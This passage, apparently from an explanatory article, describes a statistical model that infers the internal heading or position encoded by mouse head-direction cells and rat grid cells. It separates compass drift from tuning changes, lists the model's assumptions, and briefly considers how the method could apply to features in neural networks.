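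κ was lower in the dark than in the light in 10 of the 13 sessions, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). With the head fixed, κ was lower than in the other conditions in all 11 sessions with enough data. In one session shown in detail, the internal heading under head fixation turned in the same direction as the measured heading but at a different speed.

Ordinary tuning curves flattened in the dark and under head fixation, but most curves plotted against the inferred internal heading hardly changed. Some neurons did fire more or less strongly with the head fixed. The compass therefore seems to have kept working but lost its alignment with the outside world. In the terms used for features, the error was mostly in U − T, not in how the neurons encode U.

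The model also gives the error at each moment, ε = x − s. To see how it develops, Garon and colleagues fitted

change in ε = ω − γ · sin(ε) + noise

where ω is a steady drift and γ is the strength with which the surroundings pull the internal heading back. If γ is larger than ω, the pull wins and the two headings stay together. If ω is larger, the internal heading keeps turning relative to the real one. Most of the light and dark sessions were of the first kind and nearly all the head-fixed ones were of the second. This equation also separates a compass that is noisy but right on average from one that is steady but drifts away, a difference that κ alone doesn't show.

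A harder test used rat grid cells, which fire at many regularly spaced places. The data came from five sessions with four rats in an arena 150 cm across. The inferred position differed from the measured one with a standard deviation of 14 to 29 cm in the light and 20 to 33 cm in the dark. In one well-lit session, the model merged separate firing places when the researchers ignored the measured position almost entirely, and the firing places blurred when they trusted it completely.

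Garon and colleagues also ran a check on the rat data that needs no reference for the internal position. They randomly divided each session's neurons into two groups and compared the paths inferred from each group. If the inferred position were only noise in individual neurons, the two paths would disagree. An intermediate κ gave the best agreement in three of the five sessions and did about as well as ordinary tuning curves in the other two.

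### What separates drift from tuning

Nobody observed the internal heading, so its estimates depend on the model's assumptions:

- All the neurons share one internal heading. If two groups of neurons drifted apart, the model would have to describe them with a compromise.
- Once the internal heading is given, the neurons fire independently. If something else made neighbouring neurons fire together, the model could mistake it for drift.
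- The tuning curves are smooth. Without this limit, a very irregular curve could explain almost any activity.
- The measured heading scatters symmetrically around the internal one, with the same κ throughout a condition.

Because of the last assumption, the model can detect only an offset that changes during the recording. If the internal heading were always 10° ahead, the fit would shift every tuning curve by 10° and the estimated error would be zero. A fitted scale map hides a constant error in a network's feature in the same way. The version for the mice treats each moment separately, so it doesn't assume that the error changes slowly.

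To work on a neural network, the method would need several units that represent the same quantity, such as the features that respond to different ranges of a character count. It would also need a different model of noise, because a network's activations don't vary randomly when the input stays the same.

Even if the assumptions hold, some of ε, the difference between the internal heading and the measured one, may come from measurement error. *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction* (2017) had already identified moments when the activity of head-direction cells fitted another angle better than the tracked one. It lists tracking error as one possible reason, since a single camera followed two lights on the animal's head. In the rats, the size of the difference rose and fell 6 to 12 times a second, in step with a known brain rhythm, which camera errors are unlikely to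 do.

The 2017 study also suggests that the cells may follow something close to head direction, such as the direction of the animal's gaze or attention. Some of the apparent errors would then come from choosing the wrong target.
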